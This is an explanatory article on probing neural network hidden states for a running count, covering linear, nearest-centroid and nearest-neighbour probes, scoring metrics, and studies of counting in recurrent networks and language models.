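# Probing neural network activations for a running count

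## What it means to probe for a running count

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's activations carry. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes between input and output, then trains a much smaller model, called the probe, to predict some known quantity from them. Researchers have probed for parts of speech, sentiment and sentence length, among many other things. Here the quantity is a running count, the number of times some event has occurred so far.

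A network needs a running count whenever the right answer depends on how often something has happened and the input doesn't state the total. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, treat counting as the simplest case of a task in which each step depends on everything before it. They gave 205 language models strings of identical items to count. In every measurement with a clear boundary, the model eventually lost the exact count, at a median of 50 items and at 627 in the best case. They leave it as a hypothesis that this limit bears on longer and more useful tasks. A wrong answer can come from a network that never formed the count or from one that formed it but failed to output it, and the reason to probe the activations is that the output alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

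### Hidden states and the count

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the list of activations at one layer and one position in the sequence (or time step) is called a hidden state.

How a network can store a count in its hidden states depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and computes its new state from the old state and the new symbol. When it reads symbol 30, anything it retains about symbols 1 to 29 must be in the old state. The GRU and the LSTM, two recurrent designs discussed below, add learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

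In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every position has its own hidden state at every layer, and attention modules carry information between positions. A layer adds to the state at a position and does not replace it. The sum that builds up in this way is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the state after layer $\ell$, leaving aside some rescaling, as

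$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the input symbol, $a_k$ is what the attention module of layer $k$ adds, and $m_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds. Because attention can reach back to earlier positions, a transformer need not carry a count from step to step at all. It could total the targets only when the question arrives. A probe that finds no count at step 30 of a transformer is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same failure in a recurrent network.

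One artificial task will serve as the example throughout. A seed, the number that fixes a random process, generates a sequence of 60 symbols, and each symbol is a target with probability 0.1. Write $x_i = 1$ if symbol $i$ is a target and $x_i = 0$ if it is not. The running count at step $t$ is then

$$c_t = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t.$$

A full sequence holds six targets on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The researcher stores one hidden state per step, so 100 seeds give 6,000 states. About 900 of these will have a true count of zero, since the first target appears around the tenth step on average.

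### The procedure

The researcher first runs the network on all 100 sequences with its weights frozen. At each step she stores the hidden state from one chosen layer. If that layer has 256 activations, the result is a table of 6,000 rows and 256 columns.

Next she labels each row with the true count. The label has to come from the input sequence, not the network's answer, or the probe will learn to predict the network's mistakes too. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) probes a network that reads strings of four symbols, including a symbol *a* and its inverse. The labels are the number of *a*'s, the number of inverses and the difference between them, all calculated from the string and not from the network's answers.

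Then she fits the probe on the states from, say, 80 of the seeds. A linear probe predicts the count as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$, and fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions are close to the labels. Other probes look up the most similar stored states or average many decision trees. She then scores the probe on the 1,200 states from the 20 seeds she held back, for instance by exact match, the share of states for which the rounded prediction equals the true count. She has to keep each sequence entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the test set, because the states at steps 30 and 31 of the same sequence are nearly identical. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) holds out whole questions for the same reason.

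Pooling steps changes what a good score means. The 6,000 states in this recipe come from all 60 steps, so the probe must find a single readout that works at every step. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* instead fits a separate probe at each of positions 32, 64 and 100. Separate fitting prevents each probe from using position to predict the count, but, as the paper acknowledges, it cannot show that the same readout works across positions.

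### Decodable, encoded, used

A high score supports a claim about the count, and three different claims compete for it.

The count is **decodable** if a probe predicts it on held-out states better than a stated baseline. Decodability therefore depends on the states, the kind of probe and the baseline, so switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe may change the result even if the network stays the same.

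The count is **encoded** if it is decodable beyond what the input, correlated variables and an untrained network already provide. The untrained network is included because random weights alone can substantially improve a probe's accuracy. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put probes on a small image classifier before training it and found that random features alone reduced the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

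The count is **used** if changing it in the hidden state changes the network's output in the predicted way. A probe score cannot show this, so testing it requires an intervention, which is an edit to the hidden state while the network runs.

Three imagined networks, each reading the 60-symbol sequences, pull these claims apart.

*The tally network* has one unit that starts at zero and rises by one at every target. At the end of the sequence, the output layer prints the unit's value. A linear probe with a weight of one on that unit matches the count exactly at every step, which a probe given only the step number or the current symbol could not do. If a researcher changes the unit from 4 to 6 at step 30, the printed total is two higher. The count is therefore decodable, encoded and used. If the researcher cut the connection from the unit to the output, the probe would score as well as before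 and the count would still be encoded, but the network would no longer use it.

*The position network* stores only the step number $t$. Because counts grow as sequences go on, the formula $0.1t$ still accounts, in expectation, for about 52% of the variance in the count across the 6,000 states. The count is therefore decodable when the baseline guesses the same average for every state, but the network does not encode it, since its state at step 30 is the same whether the first 30 symbols included two targets or seven.

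This network can also pass a careless test of whether it uses a running count. Suppose its output layer divides the stored number, which is the position in the sequence, by ten and prints the result as its count. Changing the stored number from 30 to 50 raises the printed count by two, as if the sequence contained two more targets, although the edit changed only the position. If the researcher instead swaps in the state from another sequence at the same step but with a different true count, the printed count does not change.

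*The recording network* has 60 units, one for each symbol, and sets a unit to 1 when the corresponding symbol is a target. Its task is to repeat the sequence, and it never adds anything up. A linear probe with a weight of one on every unit adds up the units and returns the exact count at every step. One of the simplest possible probes can therefore decode the count perfectly from a network that does not count.

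Whether the recording network encodes the count depends on what "the input already provides" means. The useful comparison is with the part of the input that the state still holds. Comparing with the full sequence of symbols would rule out every network, including the tally network, because adding up the symbols always gives the right answer. The tally unit gives the total without holding any individual symbol. The recording network's state is a copy of the input, so a probe gets nothing from it that the same weights would not get from the raw symbols. The network does not use the count either, since swapping a 1 and a 0 in its memory leaves the total unchanged but makes it repeat a different sequence.

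The recording network also shows that a linear probe can count unaided if the state keeps the items apart, since a sum is a linear function of its terms. Counting is one of the few tasks for which this is true, but it weakens the usual defence of linear probes. Researchers prefer them because a linear model is supposedly too simple to carry out the task itself, so its success must reflect work the network has already done. That reasoning is sound for many properties. Alain and Bengio illustrate it by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph is in a form that a person could act on in time. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several fields talk about representation, makes a similar point about the eye. Given a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of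 objects. Restricting probes to linear models rules out that sort of decoder, but it still lets a probe add up items that the network has only stored separately.

In trained networks, too, either of these claims can be true without the other. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers that read nested brackets. A probe could decode the nesting depth, which rises with each opening bracket and falls with each closing one, early in the network, but removing the directions the probe had found made almost no difference to performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states between images changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little of the count from those states.

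### What authors mean by "encodes"

The literature does not use these words consistently, and "encodes" is the least consistent. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines it without reference to a probe: a state encodes a variable when their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, exceeds some threshold. By that standard all three imagined networks could encode the count, even the one that stores only its position. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how transformers infer a conversation partner's expertise, "encoded" means what a probe can decode. Expertise was most decodable at layer 8, where edits had no effect, and edits began to matter only near layer 36. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that a probe can properly support, but they also warn in the same survey that a property may be computable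 from a state without being encoded in it.

Other words are just as unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls all decodable information "represented". Belinkov (2021) had already objected in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" often go undefined. A reader can better judge what a paper has established by checking which baselines the probe beat and whether anyone edited the hidden state than by relying on the verb.

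### Where counting probes came from

Belinkov traces the general method to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The following year, Alain and Bengio gave it the name "probe" and a clear procedure. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to measure it without disturbing it. Their probes predicted image categories, not counts. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. A layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so the falling error shows that the categories become easier for a linear probe to read.

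Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) described the first close relative of a counting probe in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They trained a GRU with only 15 hidden units to read bracketed sums and differences one word at a time and give the result. There are two natural ways to do this. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the partial results. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. Partway through "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", just after "three", the recursive strategy holds −1 and the cumulative strategy holds 6.

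The authors computed the values that each strategy would hold at every step and trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict them from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, predictions and targets correlated at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A running count is the simplest kind of cumulative total, in which each counted item adds one.

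Comparing two rival hypotheses makes this a better experiment than one that reports only a single high score. Still, the authors' general rule that high accuracy indicates the information "is indeed computed by the network" goes too far, and the recording network is a counterexample. Their results also call for some caution, because the fit was poor for expressions with brackets nested to the right, and the decoded total drifted smoothly where the true total jumped. Their conclusion that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy seems right, but they did not test whether editing the hidden state would change the answer accordingly.

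*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) applied a counting readout to agents that act in an environment. The OpenAI team had trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and wanted to know whether the agents kept track of objects out of sight. In their test, an agent is fixed in place while six boxes move left or right at random and disappear behind walls. The trained network is kept frozen, and a new classifier with one layer of 64 units uses the LSTM state from well after the boxes have gone to predict how many went left, from zero to six. If left and right are equally likely, always answering "three" would be correct 31% of the time.

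The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse on this test than agents rewarded for reaching rarely visited situations. Agents from the earliest phase of training, when they had learned only to run and chase, did much better than every baseline, but agents from later phases lost the ability. So a count can appear and disappear during training without any link to success at the main task. The baselines included a network with frozen random weights, a comparison that many later probing studies omit. The readout does not show that the agents counted. A state with six separate left-or-right memories would work just as well, since a classifier with a hidden layer can add six items.

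Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect probes that merely memorise their labels. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues with first using a trained probe to steer a network's behaviour, in 2018. Later studies probed larger models. *RepProbe* (2026) fits a linear classifier to the last-layer state of video models that count repeated actions, using 1,000 labelled clips with counts from 1 to 20. The classifier recovers the count far more accurately than the models' own answers do. Dai and Fan probed six open-weight language models and then edited the models' internal states. In the early layers, their rounded linear readout matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Moving the final state along the probe's direction left the answer unchanged at almost every layer they tried, but shifting the states across the item positions midway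 through the network changed the answer in three of the six models.

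## Linear probes: fitting, scoring and the shape of a count

Counting studies mostly use three linear probes to turn weighted sums of activations into a count: ridge regression, multinomial logistic regression and the nearest-centroid classifier. Their scores on the same hidden states can differ quite a lot, because each probe suits a different arrangement of the counts in activation space.

### Three linear probes

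Ridge regression treats the count as a quantity. From $n$ training states $h_i$ with true counts $c_i$, it finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures the squared prediction error, and the last term penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary least-squares regression. Fitting yields one direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far along it a state lies. Ridge regression therefore predicts a count well if each additional target moves the state about the same distance in that direction. If the steps get smaller as the count rises, some predictions will be inaccurate even though the states are in the right order along the direction.

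Ridge regression uses one direction for every count, so it can also predict counts that were missing from its training data. Dai and Fan tested their readouts on counts held out entirely from training.

Multinomial logistic regression treats each count as a label. Every count $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, and the probe converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$P(c = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)} .$$

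Fitting maximizes the probability of the true labels, usually with a penalty on the weights, and the probe predicts the count with the highest score. Each count has its own weights, so the counts need not lie along a line, but the probe can also read them if they do. If a good linear regression would predict the value $x$, the probe can give each count $k$ the score $kx - k^2/2$, which is linear in the state and highest for the whole number nearest to $x$.

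This flexibility requires more training data. With 256 activations and counts from 0 to 12, ridge regression fits 257 numbers and logistic regression fits 3,341. Logistic regression also has no weights for a count that never occurs in training, so it cannot predict that count.

The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training states for each count $k$ to get a centroid $\mu_k$, and assigns a new state to the closest one:

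$$\hat{c}(h) = \arg\min_k \lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives $\lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\mu_k \cdot h + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every count, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest $\mu_k \cdot h - \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2/2$. This again gives one linear score per count, but the weights are computed directly from the averages, without optimisation. The classifier works if the states for each count form a single compact cluster and the clusters have similar spreads. If the states for 4 fell into two groups on either side of the states for 5, the centroid for 4 would lie among the states for 5.

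### Scoring the predictions

For a regression, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean count. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean scores below 0. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the prediction and the truth, in counts. Balanced accuracy works out exact match, the share of rounded predictions that are right, separately for each count and then averages over the counts, so that a rare count matters as much as a common one.

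These scores can rank two probes in opposite orders. Here are ten test states and the predictions of two invented probes:

| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Probe B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

| | $R^2$ | Mean absolute error | Exact match | Balanced accuracy |
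|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.95 | 0.57 | 20% | 21% |
| Probe B | 0.24 | 1.20 | 70% | 50% |

Probe A follows the count closely but is usually off by slightly more than 0.5, so its predictions round to a neighbouring number. Probe B is correct for counts up to 2 and predicts 2 for everything larger. Its exact-match score is fairly high only because most counts in the test set are small, as they are in the 60-symbol sequences. Probe A's predictions support the claim that the states hold an approximate magnitude, but neither probe supports the claim that they hold an exact count over the whole range.

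The gap between $R^2$ and exact match follows from what each one divides by. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured in counts. Then, approximately,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}, \qquad \text{exact match} = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Testing over a wider range of counts increases $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ and therefore $R^2$, but if $\sigma$ stays the same, the probe names the right number no more often.

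Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, report both kinds of score for real models. They hid one to ten short records, each giving a city and its audit score, in passages of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked two language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, how many records there were. In one condition the models answered immediately, and the researchers probed the state at each record's last token for the record's running index, the number of records so far.

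On held-out passages, ridge regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma, while the nearest-centroid classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 46% and 40%. These results are compatible. Every passage has a first record but only 10% have a tenth record, which gives the record index a variance of 6 in the test set. By the formulas above, Qwen's $R^2$ then implies errors with a standard deviation of about 0.73 and an exact-match rate near 50%, and Gemma's implies 1.02 and 38%.

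A single score can also hide where the errors fall. Shan and colleagues measured the noise in the state from which the model produces its answer, relative to the distance between the average states for neighbouring totals. This relative noise was about eight times as large for the highest totals as for the lowest in both models, mainly because the averages are closer together at high totals. Regression on a single direction assumes even spacing, so a pooled $R^2$ is weak evidence of whether a probe can distinguish 9 from 10.

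Exact match can also mislead, because its floor is above zero. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, a probe fitted to shuffled counts had an $R^2$ just below zero at position 64 but predicted the right count for 10% of strings. The paper's real probes for the individual symbols scored 99% to 100%, far above that floor, whereas a score of 15% would be close to it.

### Choices that change the score

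Most researchers standardise the activations before fitting by subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training states alone. Standardising does not change the predictions of unpenalised regression, because the fitted weights rescale to compensate. It does affect ridge regression, because an activation that varies little needs a large weight to influence the prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights. It also affects the nearest-centroid classifier, since a few activations with a large variance can otherwise determine which centroid is closest.

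*RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a penalised logistic probe for language models, standardises activations so that a few don't dominate the choice of penalty. Standardising can also inflate activations that hardly vary, so *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) drops nearly constant columns. In its quadratic probes, which also take products of pairs of activations as inputs, it sets a minimum for the number it divides by.

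The penalty matters most when there are more activations than training states. In the 60-symbol task, a probe fitted only at step 30 has 256 activations but only 80 training states, one per seed. Without a penalty, it can match all 80 labels exactly even if the labels are shuffled, so its training score doesn't show whether the activations encode the count. On new states, it may do worse than always guessing the mean label. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a study of networks that predict how an environment will change, got strongly negative $R^2$ values for this reason from an unpenalised probe on 768 activations. It addressed the problem by trying a range of penalties and keeping the one that did best on a held-out part of the training data.

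If a logistic regression probe can separate the classes perfectly, its weights grow without limit during training, because scaling them up always lowers the training loss. *RAPTOR* adds a penalty to keep the weights finite and chooses the penalty's strength separately for each model, layer and concept.

A penalty pulls predictions towards the mean, so the lowest counts tend to come out too high and the highest too low, which can reduce exact match at both ends of the range. It also rotates the fitted direction, because it shrinks weights most where the states vary least. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which probes for chemical properties, found that ridge regression raised $R^2$ by an average of 0.034 over ordinary regression, but used ordinary regression for its main experiments, where the direction was needed to edit states as well as to predict from them.

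Reducing the number of dimensions also reduces the amount of data needed to fit a probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the states vary most. The researcher keeps the first few components and may then whiten them, which means rescaling each to the same variance. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the count if the count contributes little to the total variance. Shan and colleagues kept 16 components for most of their probes.

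They also ran two versions of the probe that reads the final total just before the model answers. The versions differed in whitening and in a small adjustment to the centroids. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the best layer moved from 25 to 24 in Qwen and from 36 to 39 in Gemma. A claim that a model stores the count "at layer 36" could therefore be off by a few layers.

Choosing the layer is part of fitting the probe. If a researcher tests 36 layers and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck. Shan and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers through cross-validation on 20 fitting seeds, with all states from a seed in the same fold, and then scoring the chosen layer on ten other seeds. For the running index in the direct-answer condition, probe accuracy fell from 50.5% in cross-validation to 46% on the new seeds for Qwen, and rose from 37% to 40% for Gemma.

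The choice of token matters too, since a transformer may form the count only at the token where it starts its answer.

Fitting a separate probe at each step prevents it from using the step number to predict the count, but in the 60-symbol task each probe then has only 80 training states, compared with 4,800 for one fitted on all steps. A useful compromise is to fit one probe on all steps and calculate $R^2$ separately within each step, against the mean count at that step. The imagined position network would then score about zero at every step.

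### Counts on a curve

A linear probe can reach a high $R^2$ even when the counts lie on a curve. For example, a network could place the counts from 1 to 150 evenly around half a circle, without noise. The best linear readout then measures how far each point lies along the diameter. Its $R^2$ is $96/\pi^4$, about 0.986, but its typical error is about five counts, because equal steps around the circle become unequal steps along the diameter. The nearest-centroid classifier gets every count right, because each count has its own point.

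Around a full circle the linear readout fails openly. Place the counts 0 to 10 at the angles $\theta_c = 2\pi c/11$. The best linear prediction is

$$\hat{c} = 5 - \cos\theta_c - 3.41\sin\theta_c ,$$

which gives 4 for a true count of 0 and 6 for a true count of 10. Its $R^2$ is 0.63, and after rounding it is right for only one count of the eleven, the 5 in the middle. Logistic regression gets all eleven right, since each count can have weights that point towards its own place on the circle.

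*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, but to decide whether the next word fits, it has to track how many characters the current line already contains and compare that count with the width of earlier lines. The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and probed for the number of characters since the last line break.

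A linear probe after layer 1 had an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its root-mean-square error would be about five characters, and it would predict the exact count less than one time in ten. The researchers also trained logistic probes with one class for each of the 150 counts, which had a root-mean-square error of 5. Much of the error probably comes from imprecision in the model's own count, since a classifier doesn't depend on a single direction.

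Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 states for each count and applied PCA to the 150 averages to see how the counts were arranged. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix. The team had also decomposed the states into sparse features, which are directions that are active on only a small share of inputs. Ten of these features each respond to a particular stretch of the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the stretches widen as the count rises. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely.

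The curve shows in how similar the average states for different counts are. States for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for counts somewhat further apart point in opposed directions, and those for counts further apart still are similar again. The authors call this pattern ringing and explain it with a simplified model, in which each of 150 points on a circle should resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to the rest. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, but the best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the five largest components of the similarity matrix. For points on a circle, these components are sine and cosine waves, and a narrow peak built from so few waves has ripples on both sides.

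The paper gives two reasons why a model would represent the count along a curve instead of a straight line. First, if 150 counts lay on a straight ray with a readable gap between neighbours, the state for 150 would have to be far longer than the state for 1, but the network repeatedly rescales its states to a similar length. A curve can keep the lengths equal and the counts apart. Second, a curve helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors through their dot product. If each quantity were a single number, the product would grow with both and have no natural threshold at the end of the line. With curves, the head can rotate one onto the other so that the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. The researchers found heads that do this.

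They also replaced the state's component in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. So in this case the curve is part of the computation, not an artefact of averaging.

The same team had started with one-dimensional regression probes and reported that this "turned out poorly". They had not known that they needed to separate the character count from the line width, or that the model represented the line width only at the line breaks. They learned which quantities to probe for, and where, from the decomposition into features.

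T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.868 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.852 in Qwen3-8B, 0.791 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.363 in GPT-2. The best layer was never one of the first two, and the median was layer 6, whereas Haiku's count is already readable after layer 1. For all the models except GPT-2, three components captured between 94% and 98% of the variance in the averages. Many sparse features again had hill-shaped responses, with peaks spread over nearly the whole line.

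The replication also shows that a linear probe's score can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Pythia-160m had an $R^2$ of 0.744 but correctly predicted only 36% of line breaks, while Gemma-3-4B had an $R^2$ of 0.491 even though the Gemma-3 models predicted between 64% and 75% of them. Three components captured 98% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B's averages, so the averages can form a smooth curve even when a linear probe reads the count poorly from individual states. Gemma-3-4B may hold the count in a form that a classifier would read better, but T-Tech did not report results for one.

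A periodic code is harder still for a single direction to read, because the state returns to the same place every few counts, like the last digit of a number. One circle with a period of 3 cannot distinguish 2 from 5, but adding a second circle with a period of 5 gives each count from 0 to 14 its own combination. A nearest-centroid classifier identifies all 15 counts without error, while the best linear readout has an $R^2$ of about 0.11. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work found periodic representations of numbers in both small transformers and large language models. A researcher who suspects a period $T$ can fit ridge regressions to $\cos(2\pi c/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi c/T)$ instead of $c$.

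In the line-break replication, T-Tech measured the angle of each average in the plane of the first two components and fitted a period of about 155 for Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2. This is roughly one turn per line, so the code doesn't repeat within the range of counts. Every line had the same width, so the experiment cannot show whether the period comes from the model or from the text. It also cannot separate the number of characters so far from the number remaining, because the two always add up to 150. The Haiku study used varied widths, which do separate them.

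### Counting in a chain of thought

Shan and colleagues also let their two models generate a chain of thought, the text a model produces before its answer, in which the models usually listed the records one by one. The researchers took the state at the end of each listed item and labelled it with the item's place in the list. Ten totals and 30 seeds gave them 200 chains of thought for fitting and 100 for testing, including those that led to wrong answers. They standardised the states, kept 16 whitened components and fitted both a nearest-centroid classifier and a logistic regression. Cross-validation selected layer 19 of Qwen and layer 17 of Gemma.

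The researchers then froze these probes and applied them to passages in which the records named flowers or animals instead of cities. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy of the nearest-centroid classifier, then that of logistic regression. Chance is 10%.

| Model | Cities | Flowers | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 19 | 58.9% / 68.1% | 58.6% / 61.7% | 55.9% / 70.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 17 | 71.8% / 78.0% | 70.7% / 78.8% | 72.4% / 72.5% |

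For cities, logistic regression beats the nearest-centroid rule by nine points in Qwen and six in Gemma. Both probes use the same 16 components, so the states for one index probably do not form the round, equally spread clusters that suit the nearest-centroid rule. The scores change little from cities to flowers or animals, so the probes probably did not learn something about city names. The authors acknowledge that the probes could still depend on the length of the text so far or on printed item numbers, because both carry over to the new passages.

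For Qwen, the paper reports a nearest-centroid accuracy of 98% with a chain of thought and 46% without. These figures come from a more favourable sample than the table's, made up of 30 passages with ten records each, all chosen because the model had listed the records correctly and in one numbered format. The 58.9% in the table covers lists of every length and format, so it is the better estimate of how readable the running index usually is.

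At the token before the answer, the two probes read the final total with 99% and 100% accuracy in Qwen, and both were about 70% accurate in Gemma. Without a chain of thought, this readout depended more on the type of record. Moving from cities to flowers cut nearest-centroid accuracy from 67% to 50% in Qwen and from 58% to 43% in Gemma.

In lists without numbers, the researchers replaced one item's states with those of the next item. Qwen then skipped ahead to the record after the copied item in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back the item's own states instead, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so twice. The copied states contain the record itself as well as any count, so the models may have continued from the record rather than from a number.

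## Nearest-neighbour and random-forest probes

Nearest-neighbour and random-forest probes do not assume that the counts lie along a line, so a researcher can fit them alongside a linear probe to check whether the linear probe has missed a curved code. They also have weaknesses that linear probes lack, some of which can make a network look worse at counting than it is.

No published study appears to have fitted either kind of probe to a running count. Shan and colleagues came closest with their nearest-centroid classifier, which resembles a nearest-neighbour probe that stores a single average state for each count. The experiments below are about word forms, object counts in images, and recordings from animals' brains, and worked examples cover what they leave out.

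### How a nearest-neighbour probe works

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe has no weights to fit. The researcher stores every training state with its true count. To read a new state $h$, she measures its distance to all the stored states, picks the $k$ closest, and combines their counts. She can take a vote, which returns the most common count among the neighbours, or an average:

$$\hat{c}(h) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(h)} c_i ,$$

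where $N_k(h)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest stored states. If five neighbours have the counts 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the vote gives 5 and the average gives 4.6, which also rounds to 5. If they have the counts 2, 2, 2, 7 and 7, the vote gives 2 but the average gives 4, which is nobody's count. Averaging works well when noise scatters the neighbours on both sides of the truth. Voting is safer when the counts lie on a curve that passes close to itself.

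*LeJEPA* (2025), a paper on training encoders without labels, uses a variant that fixes a radius instead of $k$ and averages the labels of all stored states within that radius. The average therefore includes more neighbours where the stored states are denser.

With $k = 1$, each training state is its own nearest neighbour, so the probe is always right on its training states and the training score is uninformative. A larger $k$ averages out noise but favours common counts. If only six stored states have a count of 12, a vote among 25 neighbours will rarely return 12, even if the network clearly separates 12 from 11. The researcher should choose $k$ using held-out training seeds.

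The distance measure also affects what a nearest-neighbour probe can find. Euclidean distance, the usual choice, compares two states activation by activation. Cosine distance compares only their directions, so if a network stored the count purely in the length of its state, a probe using cosine distance could not recover it.

Euclidean distance has the opposite problem, because the directions with the most variance dominate it. Among the language models they studied in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that a single principal component accounted for at least 90% of the variance of hidden states in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A kNN probe on the raw states of such a layer would mostly match states with similar values on that component, regardless of their counts. Standardising the activations often helps, and whitening the principal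 components removes the imbalance completely.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Giving every dimension the same weight creates a new problem when there are many dimensions. Suppose a state has 256 activations, and each rises by 0.2 for every target, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single activation gives a poor estimate of the count, but a linear probe can average all 256. Its error has a standard deviation of about 0.31 counts, and it predicts the exact count 89% of the time.

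A kNN probe uses the same signal through the distances between states. One extra target adds about $256 \times 0.2^2 \approx 10$ to the squared distance between two states. Noise gives the squared distances from a test state to the stored states a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6 \times 256} \approx 39$, so many of the nearest states will have counts that are off by one, and some by two. With 4,096 activations and the same total signal, the extra target still adds 10, but the standard deviation rises to 157.

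Reducing the number of dimensions with PCA would make kNN work here, because the states vary far more along the count direction than along any other, so PCA would find that direction first. Given enough data, a linear probe can also find a direction with too little variance for PCA to keep, because it learns how heavily to weight each activation, whereas a kNN probe cannot learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

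This may partly explain a result in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models. The study compared kNN and linear probes using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a probe misses members of a class or wrongly assigns other cases to it. The kNN probe could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but its F1 was low enough that the study favoured linear probing. The two methods performed similarly on the harder tasks.

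Neuroscientists have had more success with kNN by first learning a space in which distance reflects similarity in time or behaviour. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) introduced CEBRA, which trains a neural network to compress recordings of brain activity. Training pulls similar moments together and pushes others apart. A kNN probe then makes predictions from the compressed states, using cosine distance and a $k$ of 1, 4, 9, 16 or 25.

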